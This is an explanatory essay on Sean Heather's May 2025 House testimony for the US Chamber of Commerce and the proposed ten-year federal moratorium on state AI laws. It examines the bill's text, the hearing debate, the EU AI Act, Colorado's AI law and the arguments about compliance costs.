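# Sean Heather's May 2025 testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce and the preemption of state AI laws

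## What was the hearing about, and what ban on state AI laws was Congress considering?

On 21 May 2025 Sean Heather, a senior vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, testified about AI regulation before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The House was about to vote on a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states, counties and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Heather had come to talk about Europe, but when a congressman asked him about the clause, he said the Chamber would support it.

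The Chamber is a private lobby for American business. It is separate from the Department of Commerce, the federal agency to which the same part of the bill gave $500 million. The hearing's official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), lists Heather's field as international regulatory affairs and antitrust (competition law). He told the members that he led the Chamber's work on international regulation and was there to offer an international perspective, which suggests that state legislation was not his usual subject.

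The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade held the hearing, and Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, chaired it. Bilirakis wanted to know how Congress could help the AI industry grow "without losing the race to write the global AI rule book." The subcommittee had planned the hearing before the ban began to move through the House, but Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, remarked that it had "kind of turned into a debate about the proposed moratorium." Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, also considered the arguments over the moratorium the most notable part of the hearing.

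Three other witnesses sat with Heather:

- Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research center concerned with the harms of AI, opposed the moratorium.
- Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to pass it.
- Marc Bhargava, a managing director at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, wanted one national framework instead of many state ones.

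### Preemption with nothing in its place

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states by statute from making or enforcing their own rules in a field. Congress usually sets federal rules at the same time. Companies then follow rules from one legislature instead of fifty, and people who relied on a state protection get a federal one, which may be weaker or stronger.

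The moratorium would have suspended state AI rules without putting federal AI rules in their place. Suppose a state requires employers to tell job applicants when software has screened them. If a federal law replaced the state's, applicants might get a federal notice instead, but under the moratorium they would lose the notice until the ten years ran out or Congress passed a new law.

Congress can block state AI laws without a federal AI law in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), but such preemption is uncommon. Some critics argued that the proposed ban went beyond what the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, allows. Obernolte answered that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

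Members of both parties told the subcommittee that they wanted a federal framework, but they disagreed about whether to suspend state laws before Congress had agreed on one. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in a statement read for him that Republicans would suspend state laws "without any proposed replacement." He added that the House's own AI task force, which Obernolte had chaired, had advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it ever preempted state AI laws. Obernolte thought waiting was a mistake. He said that states had passed privacy laws first, had come to feel "a creative ownership" over them, and were now the main opponents of a national privacy standard. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, instead blamed House Republican leaders, who she said had killed the last federal privacy bill under pressure from the industry. She argued that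 a ban on state laws would give Congress one more reason not to act.

Both accounts of the privacy fight may be partly true. Either way, nothing in the clause required Congress to pass a framework during the ten years.

### What section 43201 would have done

The ban was subsection (c) of section 43201 in the version of *H.R. 1* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed. The section begins by giving the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 2034, to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI and automation. Within the department, the money could be spent on replacing old business systems, adopting AI models and improving cybersecurity.

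The moratorium would have bound states and their "political subdivisions" (counties, cities and other local governments). It would have placed no duty on companies. It would have barred only enforcement, so a legislature could have kept passing AI laws, but nobody in the state government could have enforced them. DLA Piper noted that the text left unclear whether a state could wait until the ten years ended and then pursue a company for its conduct during that time.

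The ban covered any state or local law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. An AI model meant a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system meant any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI. An automated decision system meant any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making."

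That last definition is very wide. It explicitly includes statistical modeling and data analytics, so it would cover a tenant-screening score built with decades-old statistics as well as a chatbot that ranks applicants. Pallone's statement listed the kinds of state law he thought were at stake: duties to disclose the use of AI, limits on deepfakes in elections, protections for people whom an AI system denies health care, housing, education or work, and rules on how states and cities buy AI.

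The period was ten years from the day the act became law. As for exemptions, a state could go on enforcing a law that met all of these conditions:

1. Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that AI was easier to adopt.
2. It imposed no substantive requirement on AI, whether about design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax or anything else. A requirement could stand if it came from federal law, or if a generally applicable law imposed it in the same manner on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
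3. It charged no fee and demanded no bond, unless the charge was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

A state could also enforce any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty." Read literally, this exception would have given state legislatures a reason to criminalize violations of AI rules they wanted to keep.

The criminal exemption had not yet been added to the version in print on the morning Heather testified, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* (2025) as reported from committee. That version's ban covered any law "regulating" AI and did not mention interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material and criminal penalties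 for AI abuses (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). The exemption was a real concession, but the reference to interstate commerce was probably a minor one, since most commercial AI products are sold across state lines. The phrase "otherwise regulating" left the ban's reach about the same.

### One hiring tool, two state laws

An employer might buy software that scores each job applicant out of 100, and have a recruiter interview the twenty with the highest scores. The software would be an automated decision system under the bill, because it issues a score that materially influences a human decision.

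Suppose first that the state has a rule written only for AI hiring tools. Employers must test the tool for bias every year, keep the results and tell applicants about the tool, or pay a civil fine. The moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing this rule because the rule regulates an automated decision system by name, is meant to restrain the tool rather than help anyone deploy it, requires testing and paperwork that no comparable non-AI method requires, and carries no criminal penalty.

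Suppose the state also has an ordinary employment discrimination law, with civil penalties, that does not mention AI. The tool marks down women, and the state's civil rights agency brings a case against the employer. Obernolte was sure that the agency could go ahead. He told the hearing that anyone who thought otherwise should "read the freaking bill." He said a state could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI, including its laws on fraudulent and deceptive business practices. Thierer described the clause the same way, and Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, summarized the exemptions as alternatives, any one of which would be enough to exempt a state law.

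The bill's text does not support that reading well. It joins the three conditions with "and," so a law must meet all three, and only the second favors generally applicable laws. A discrimination law may satisfy the second condition, since it treats a biased algorithm as it would treat a biased paper test, but it fails the first because its purpose is not to make AI easier to deploy. Gabriel Weil, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, concluded that neither the House-passed text nor the committee's earlier version appeared to support the claim that generally applicable law was exempt.

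The discrimination case might also have survived if a court had decided that a law that never mentions AI is not a law "regulating" AI, and so needs no exemption from the ban. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* said this was possible because courts presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law unless it says so clearly, so they might read an ambiguous ban as covering only laws aimed directly at AI. An employer's lawyers could reasonably have replied that if the ban never covered general laws, Congress had little reason to set terms for them in the exemptions.

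Kak saw much the same risk in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). She said it was reasonable to read one of the exceptions as letting a state such as California keep enforcing its privacy law, but nobody could count on the courts to agree. That seems right. Obernolte may well have been sincere about what the clause was meant to do, and many judges might have reached his result, but the exemption he cited gave little support for it. Changing an "and" to an "or" would have removed most of the doubt.

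### Why the ban was in a budget bill

The clause moved quickly. Energy and Commerce Committee staff published the text on 11 May, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. Pallone tried and failed to strike it during the committee's drafting session, and early on 14 May the committee voted 29 to 24 to advance it, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The Budget Committee, which had to assemble the whole package, voted the package down on 16 May but approved it late on 18 May by 17 to 16, with four members voting "present," according to the House Budget Committee's *On Favorably Reporting the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to the House* (2025). Pallone missed the hearing on 21 May because he had spent the night in the Rules Committee arguing against the bill. The Rules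 Committee also turned away an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present." The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, May 21st, 2025* (2025) lists the vote under the previous day because the House was still in the same legislative session. No Democrat voted for the bill, and two Republicans voted against it. The vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI because the moratorium was a minor item in a huge package of tax and spending measures.

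The package was a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass it without the Democratic votes that an ordinary bill to block state AI laws would have needed. But reconciliation bills must stick to spending, revenue and the federal debt limit. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that is not really about the budget, and it takes 60 votes to overturn a ruling that upholds the objection.

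Democrats said in committee that a ban on enforcing state laws did not look like a budget measure. Obernolte replied that the section's purpose was to spend $500 million modernizing federal systems, and that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of doing so. At the hearing, he said Republicans had wanted to bring the federal government the productivity gains that private industry was getting from AI, but that it would have been "nonsensical" to spend the money while an array of state legislation interfered with the work. State legislatures had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in the first five months of the year. In an opening statement read out by a colleague, committee chairman Brett Guthrie argued that if state rules held developers back, the tools the government needed might never exist or might cost taxpayers more.

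This has some merit, since a company that sells to the Department of Commerce usually sells to everyone else too. But the $500 million was for one department, while the ban covered every AI product in interstate commerce, including tenant-screening and hiring software that the department would never buy. The ban was also not a condition attached to a grant, because the states were to receive none of the money.

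Obernolte's other remarks explain the clause better than the spending does. He spoke of alarm at the number of state bills, and said that two innovators in a garage could not cope with a thousand different laws as a large company could. He also said that nobody wanted the ban to last ten years, that he would like to see "months, not years," and that its length was meant to send a message that everyone needed to come to the table. On that account, the moratorium was meant to press Congress to write a national law, and putting it in the budget bill meant it could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. The Senate removed the clause before President Trump signed the bill on 4 July, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

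## What did Heather say about state laws and the moratorium?

Heather said very little about the moratorium. He gave the subcommittee a written statement and a five-minute opening speech, but he took a position on the moratorium only when Obernolte asked him for one during questioning. Most of the rest of his testimony concerned the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is.

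Heather kept to the hearing's advertised subject. According to the R Street Institute, Thierer's employer, the committee's memo for the hearing focused on how the EU was regulating AI and whether it was discriminating against American firms. The hearing also covered the growing number of state AI laws.

### The case against the EU AI Act

Heather (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, begins with what American business could lose. The United States sells Europe $75 billion more in services each year than it buys. American private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's, and American developers produced 40 of that year's leading models, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe. Heather argues that this lead depends on rules that encourage investment and risk-taking, and that Europe fell behind because it lacked them. For this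 argument he relies on a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

Heather's first objection to the Act is that EU lawmakers did not check what their existing laws already covered. He points out that European consumer protection and product liability laws apply to AI, as do the rules for sectors such as medical devices, finance and cars. He reasoned in his opening remarks that AI is "a technology, less so a product or service," so a law about a product does not become obsolete when the product has AI in it. For example, EU law on medical devices already applied to software that reads hospital scans. On Heather's argument, lawmakers should have asked what that law did not cover before they added a second set of duties.

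He also thinks the Act counts too many uses of AI as "high-risk." Systems in that class face strict requirements before a company can sell them in Europe, and some may need testing and regulatory approval. Heather complains that the Act labels entire sectors high-risk despite differences between the applications within them. He also objects to putting high-risk duties on all general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks.

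His longest objection is to the draft code of practice, a guide of more than a hundred pages for companies that provide general-purpose models. The code was voluntary, but Heather expected it to become the benchmark for compliance with the Act. Under the draft, a developer would have to describe a model's architecture, size and limitations to the EU's AI Office, to companies building on the model and potentially to the public. Heather warned that someone could use this information to misuse a powerful system, and that companies would have less reason to invest in know-how they had to disclose. He added that the draft did not require strong enough security at the AI Office, which would store the information. His Chamber colleagues Heiber and Torres (2024) had made similar complaints about an earlier draft.

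Heather was less careful about this point when he spoke than in his written statement. When Guthrie asked him what European-style rules would do to small startups, he replied that the Act itself would require companies to disclose their know-how to competitors, including Chinese ones. His written statement attributes the disclosure duties to the draft code and says that they go further than the Act does.

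The fines can reach about $37 million or seven percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is greater. Heather expected European regulators to use them mainly against American companies. When Bilirakis remarked that American firms had paid 83 percent of all fines under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, Heather agreed that Europe "has fallen in love with fines." He said that in competition cases, too, the EU kept its biggest fines for American companies accused of abusing a dominant position and fined cartels far less, even though cartels are about the worst violation there is. He acknowledged that European courts had annulled some of these fines and reduced others.

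Heather therefore wanted the United States to review European policies, encourage its allies, when warranted, not to copy them, and push back when Europe discriminated against American firms. These requests concern foreign policy and trade, and a president could act on most of them without a new AI law.

### One paragraph on the states

Heather discusses state laws near the end of his written statement, under the heading of global adoption. He describes the "Brussels Effect," the tendency of EU rules to become standards elsewhere, as happened with the GDPR. He gives Canada's and Brazil's proposed AI laws as examples, then turns to the United States in a four-sentence paragraph.

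In that paragraph he says that Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia have introduced AI regulations "echoing the EU's approach." He describes only Colorado's, which requires annual impact assessments, as he says EU rules do. He worries that more states will adopt such policies and create "a fragmented regulatory landscape," which would make compliance harder for companies that operate in several states and stifle innovation.

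Heather has two distinct complaints about state laws. He says they are too burdensome, because they resemble Europe's, and that they differ from one another. A single federal law as strict as the EU's would resolve the second complaint but make the first one worse. Fifty identical and very light state laws would resolve both without any action by Congress. Heather treats the two complaints as one and does not say which matters more to the Chamber.

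Heather's written statement never mentions preemption or the moratorium, although committee staff had published the moratorium ten days before the hearing. Heather writes that it is crucial to prevent the spread of Europe's approach, but he does not say how Congress should prevent it in the United States.

His spoken opening was similar. He gave three reasons why Americans should care about European AI rules: the United States needs trading partners, the EU model could spread "around the world and across the States," and American companies should not have to put up with discrimination. He named the same four states and repeated the warning about fragmentation, but left out the detail about Colorado's impact assessments. Kak and Thierer both took sides on the moratorium in their opening remarks, but Heather did not mention it.

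### The exchange with Obernolte

So when Obernolte's turn came, he summarized the other witnesses' positions, counting Bhargava as a supporter with some caveats, and then asked Heather whether the Chamber thought the moratorium was "a good idea or a bad idea."

Heather began his answer, about ninety words in the transcript, by responding to Trahan. Trahan had just argued that Congress could learn from Europe's experience of regulating technology first, meaning that it should study how Europe protects consumers. Heather said he couldn't agree more, but the lesson he drew was that the EU would never leave AI rules to each member country.

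He then said that the United States should not be like Europe, should stop both "international patchworks and domestic patchworks," and should not rush to regulate. "We need to get it right," he said, so "taking a timeout to discuss it at a Federal level is important." He ended by saying, "We would support a moratorium."

In his answer, Heather cited Europe as both a model and a warning. He liked that the EU has one set of AI rules but disliked the rules themselves. However, the EU achieves uniformity by passing a law that applies to all its member states, while the moratorium would have restricted the states without a comparable national law in place.

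Heather's word "timeout" suggests a pause meant to give Congress time to talk and presumably decide something. Obernolte described the ban in much the same way, but the clause itself set no such purpose. Heather's phrase "a moratorium" could mean that he accepted the clause's terms or that he was endorsing the general idea of a pause. Obernolte did not ask a follow-up question and used the rest of his five minutes to defend the clause himself.

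### What he told Fry, Joyce and Evans

Later, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the United States was at risk of creating a "permission culture," in which companies need approval before they can release something new. "I don't know that we are at risk of doing that here yet," Heather said, but he added that the states were moving in that direction. He did not name a state bill that required prior approval. The only state duty he describes in his testimony is Colorado's impact assessment, which is very different from a permit because a company carries it out on its own system.

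John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and a physician, asked whether the EU had found gaps in its health care laws before it passed the AI Act. Heather said he was not aware of any in the rules for medical devices or drugs. He then applied the point to the United States, calling it "a really important distinction when people are talking about moratorium," which was his only other reference to the ban. He said that rules already existed and that the focus should be on the product, the service and the outcome, whatever technology had produced them.

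This is the closest he came to defending the moratorium on its merits. If existing law already covers most of the harm that AI does, the public loses little when AI-specific laws are suspended. Heather did not state that conclusion himself, and his example fit the argument poorly. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, had raised a Washington Post investigation into the New Orleans police, who had secretly used facial recognition cameras in ways inconsistent with a 2022 city ordinance. Heather said this sounded like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue." But the ordinance was itself a local rule on an AI technology, so the moratorium could well have stopped the city from enforcing it.

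Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, had voted against his state's AI law as a state legislator. He asked whether the Chamber had figures on how a patchwork of contradictory state laws would affect public finances or revenue, and on the benefits of a national policy. Heather said he had no data on government spending. For the private sector, he repeated an estimate Guthrie had mentioned, that complying with one element of the EU AI Act costs €330,000. He expected some of the thousand or more bills before state and local lawmakers to pass, and said each would bring a compliance cost for every company that wanted to do business there. He did not know of good data on what companies would have to spend in Colorado. "I think we are very early days," he said, since such laws were not necessarily in operation yet.

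Heather's candid answer means that he had no measurement of the cost of the problem the moratorium was supposed to solve. Evans then asked whether national rules would bring in more revenue than a patchwork of state laws. Heather replied that AI might add some $16 trillion to the global economy, all of which governments would tax. His written statement gives the figure as $15.7 trillion by 2030 and cites the accounting firm PwC. That estimate covers everything AI might contribute, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on having one set of American rules.

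Heather had a better argument, but he applied it only to foreign markets. When Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, asked how European laws had affected American exporters, Heather said that large companies can build the systems they need to comply with different countries' rules, at some added cost, while small and medium-sized ones end up locked out. Obernolte and Bhargava both made the same argument about differences between states.

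### What he left open

Heather in effect endorsed a pause while Congress deliberated. He did not discuss the ten-year term or the exemptions, or say what should happen if Congress failed to agree. He also did not say which uses of AI a federal framework should cover, what companies would have to do, who would enforce it, or whether it should override state laws permanently.

A sympathetic reader could infer some of this from his criticisms of Europe. Congress would review existing law before adding to it, reserve strict duties for a narrow set of dangerous uses, and leave trade secrets alone. Heather probably would have agreed with all of that, but he presented these points as European mistakes. He said the Chamber had published AI policy principles in 2019 and had spent the previous fifteen months updating them, but he didn't list any. Bhargava was more specific. He told members that federal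 rules could require companies to disclose where their data comes from and how they train and test their models, as long as the requirements stayed minimal. The Chamber did offer Congress its own principles in testimony at a later hearing, in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

Heather may have said more in his written answers to follow-up questions, which members could send the witnesses until June 5. His answers are on page 219 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's printed record and Kak's start on page 220, so his must be short. The online text edition of the record omits his answers.

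Most accounts from the time correctly identified the subject of Heather's testimony. In a preview on its website, *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, the R Street Institute expected him to warn about the EU AI Act and "copycat efforts across the United States." News From The States also reported that he warned about laws that follow the Act too closely.

Another News From The States article had Heather saying that the EU enacted its AI law to prevent the kind of patchwork now forming in America. That is close to his words, but it makes the law sound like a sensible remedy, which is nearly the opposite of what he argued. He told the subcommittee that the EU exists to maintain a single market and keep its members from creating a patchwork of laws. He attributed the AI Act itself to excessive caution, pride in being first to regulate, and a wish for independence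 from foreign technology.

The newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025) put the moratorium at the center of the hearing and reported its supporters' argument that inconsistent state laws would hinder innovation, burden small startups and fracture the national market. This is a fair account of the whole hearing, but most of that argument came from Thierer, Bhargava and Obernolte. A summary that credits Heather with a worked-out argument for a federal framework overstates what he said.

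## Do his arguments against state AI laws hold up?

Heather argued his case briefly, so a fair test of it has to include what Thierer and Bhargava added. Together they made four claims: that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, that American states are copying Europe, that a patchwork of state laws is costly, and that existing law already covers most of the harm. The cost argument is probably the best, though none of the three witnesses could quantify the cost.

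### Europe's bar on separate national rules

Heather was right about European law. Under the AI Act's first recital (one of the numbered reasons at the start of the law), member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI unless the Act authorizes it. Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the EU feared member states would break up the single market by writing their own rules.

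But the EU barred national rules in the same regulation that set the common duties. The European Commission published a draft in April 2021, and the EU's lawmakers signed the final text in June 2024. Opponents of the moratorium objected to preempting state laws before national rules were in place. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, accused Republicans of "putting the cart before the horse," and Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, told them to pass national protections before dealing with preemption. Even Bhargava's historical example fits their view better than Heather's. He credited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 with ending a patchwork of early state internet laws, and he said it supplied a national framework.

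Obernolte answered that states that legislate first will later resist a federal law, as he thought they had on privacy. Darren Soto, another Florida Democrat, concluded from the same history that states have to act in the meantime because Congress takes so long over technology bills. Bilirakis replied that Democratic leaders, too, had blocked a privacy bill. If he is right, that counts against the moratorium, because a pause that depends on Congress acting is risky when both parties' leaders have a record of stopping such bills.

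The AI Act also leaves member states more room than Heather's "never" suggests. It does not affect national labor law or child protection law that is not specific to AI. Article 2(11), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, also lets member states pass laws more favorable to workers on how employers use AI. A member state could, for example, give workers extra rights when software monitors them. Under the moratorium, an American state probably could not have enforced such a law with civil penalties. National authorities in Europe also handle much of the AI Act's enforcement.

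Europe has since delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, through an amending regulation published in July 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is now August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard appeared only in October 2026. The delay partly supports Heather, who told the subcommittee he doubted the Europeans knew how to enforce the rules they had written.

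The EU delayed the Act more than it loosened it. Relief meant for small businesses now extends to companies with fewer than 750 staff. But the same regulation bans AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent, and it gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of some systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees with Heather that the Act is too demanding on high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real."

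On privacy, Heather predicted that Europe would reopen the GDPR because the law had gone too far. The Commission did propose changes in November 2025. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states settled their negotiating position only in October 2026 and want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

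The delay somewhat strengthens Heather's comparison. The AI Act's general provisions have applied since February 2025, but its main duties for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. For almost three years, member states arguably cannot write their own general rules for such software, even though those duties are not yet in effect. That resembles the "timeout" he wanted, except that the EU has already written the duties and set their start date.

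### Colorado and the European model

Heather's only specific evidence that states were copying Europe was that Colorado's law, like Europe's, required impact assessments. Kak told the subcommittee that the comparison was "not grounded in fact." She said Colorado's law required basic disclosures in high-impact settings and assessments of whether systems matched companies' claims. Later in the hearing, she said that European and state laws had nothing in common.

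Heather and Kak both overstated their case. Colorado's 2024 act was built around "high-risk" AI systems, as the EU's is, and divided duties between the companies that develop a system and those that use it. It required more than Kak mentioned. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* also lists risk-management programs as a requirement.

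Even so, the EU's duties are much heavier, and the law that replaced Colorado's act in 2026 is lighter still:

| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in regulated products | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Automated tools that materially influence a consequential decision |
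| **Main duties** | Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and registration | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk management, annual impact assessments | Notice, explanation of adverse outcomes, human review on request, record-keeping |
| **Start** | December 2027 or August 2028 | Never took effect | January 2027 |

The EU also bans some uses of AI outright and regulates general-purpose models, and Colorado's 2024 act did neither.

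The impact assessment was the one duty that Heather described as European, but it was a poor example because Colorado's requirement was broader than the EU's. Smuha explains that in the EU, the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights falls on public authorities that use high-risk systems, and on those who use them to judge people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Colorado's requirement went well beyond those cases and applied to private employers, for example.

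His claim also applies to only some of the state bills. About half of them concerned deepfakes, according to Kak, and a ban on faking a candidate's voice before an election draws little from the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

The measures Heather named did not spread as he feared. Virginia's governor had already vetoed an AI bill, as Guthrie mentioned at the hearing. Texas lawmakers dropped most of the European-style duties from their bill, and the version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 mainly forbids deliberate misuse, such as building AI to discriminate unlawfully.

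Colorado's act lasted longest, but nobody ever had to comply with it. The state had postponed it from February to June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel. Three days later a judge suspended enforcement. The legislature then voted to replace the act, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14. The new law takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

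Virginia's veto supports the view that states can correct their own mistakes and that Congress had no need to step in. Colorado's retreat is weaker evidence for it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state laws among the pressures behind the change, along with the EU's decision to delay. Polis had also asked Congress to override the 2024 act, which he had signed with open misgivings.

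### What a patchwork costs

Bhargava gave the best evidence on compliance costs because he had paid them himself. Before he became an investor, he founded a digital-assets company that Coinbase later bought. He said the company struggled against a larger rival because it lacked the lawyers and compliance staff to check each state's rules. Those were financial rules, not AI laws, but the same problem applies. A legal team costs roughly as much for a company with twenty customers as for one with twenty thousand, so the small company pays far more per customer.

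Thierer added that state bills defined basic terms differently, including "artificial intelligence" itself. A startup might count as a developer in one state and not in the next. Some opponents of the moratorium accepted the general point. Trahan, for example, said that a patchwork was bad for innovation, business and consumers.

Supporters' numbers are much weaker than their argument. The figure of more than 1,000 bills counts proposals, and most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 AI measures adopted by states in 2025. Even 100 is a poor measure of the burden, because a single badly drafted law on hiring tools could cost a private startup far more than a law on how a state agency buys software, which would cost it nothing.

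Neither Guthrie nor Heather named a source for the €330,000 estimate for one part of the EU AI Act, but it almost certainly comes from a 2021 cost study for the European Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. That study put the cost of setting up a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. So €330,000 is the top of a range, and it applies to a company that sells high-risk AI and has no such system yet. Many makers of medical devices, for example, already have one.

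More importantly, €330,000 is the cost of complying with a single uniform law, not several different ones. Thierer and Fry cited a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that European businesses spend 40 percent of their IT budgets on complying with regulation, but that figure doesn't isolate the cost of differences between countries either. If anything, both figures are evidence that a federal framework could be expensive too.

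The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much of the work of complying with one law a company can reuse for the next. Suppose that complying with the first state's law on hiring software costs $100,000. If nine other states have similar laws and 90 percent of the work carries over, each adds $10,000, and all ten cost $190,000. If nothing carries over, they cost $1 million. Supporters of the moratorium talked as if companies could typically reuse nothing, but they offered no evidence on how much the laws overlapped.

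Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so it didn't produce the cost data that Heather lacked. Technology companies said the act would impose significant costs and drive business out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Their fears were probably sincere and clearly influenced legislators, but they are forecasts from companies that wanted the law changed.

Small companies do not all have the same interests. Kak pointed out that many of AI's customers are small businesses, which need protection from sellers who exaggerate what their products can do. Small developers that build on a large company's model also need to know how it works to find and fix its faults. A legislature worried about startups can exempt them or reduce their duties, as the EU has done, without blocking the laws of fifty states.

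A patchwork of fifty conflicting laws on hiring software would still be a real burden, especially for the companies that Bhargava invests in. That is a reason to pass one national law on hiring software, but it does little to justify suspending laws on election deepfakes or on a city's own use of facial recognition.

### Whether existing law is enough

Heather only sketched the case for relying on existing law, but Thierer made it more fully in his written testimony. He listed laws on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights laws, product recalls, liability for defective products, and remedies developed by judges. Democratic officials had said much the same. In 2023 the heads of four federal enforcement agencies said that their existing powers covered automated systems, and in 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general advised that the state's consumer protection and anti-discrimination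 laws applied to AI as they would to anything else.

Kak herself mentioned a case that offers some evidence for this. The Federal Trade Commission did not need an AI law to act against the drugstore chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that kept misidentifying people in its stores.

But it acted after the shoppers had been wrongly identified, and Kak's main reply was that some harms cannot be undone. Her example was a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A lawsuit blames the company for his death. She wanted rules that would keep such products from being built. The case shows why prevention matters, but not that the state laws of 2025 would have prevented his death. Many of them required only disclosure, and a notice that a chatbot is not a person might have made no difference.

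A less dramatic but seemingly more serious weakness in Thierer's case is that people can use a discrimination law only if they suspect discrimination, and an applicant rejected by software may not know that software was involved. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, said that people often do not know when AI is making a decision about a loan or a job interview. Kak described AI systems that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. In cases like these, a duty to tell people about the system and explain its decision makes the older laws easier to use. The moratorium would have blocked many such state requirements.

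Thierer's main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. It is a fair precedent for Congress restraining states while a new market grows. But blocking a state safety rule exposes the people it protected, which is a different kind of harm from lost tax revenue. The 1998 act also targeted taxes that singled out the internet, so it is a better model for a narrower moratorium that barred only rules treating AI worse than comparable technology. And Congress first passed the act for three years, kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016, so the AI ban could also have lasted far longer than the months Obernolte hoped for.

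Thierer also cited a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. That law restrained federal safety regulators, so it is a weak precedent for overriding states.

Lawmakers who dislike heavy regulation have kept finding gaps in existing law. Two days before the hearing, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, posted without the subject's consent. The House had passed it 409 to 2, and Guthrie praised it as a narrow law that filled an identified gap. Kak noted that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress did. The EU had also looked for gaps, though Heather complained that it failed to review its existing law. According to Smuha, the Commission decided to legislate partly because of an expert group's findings on gaps.

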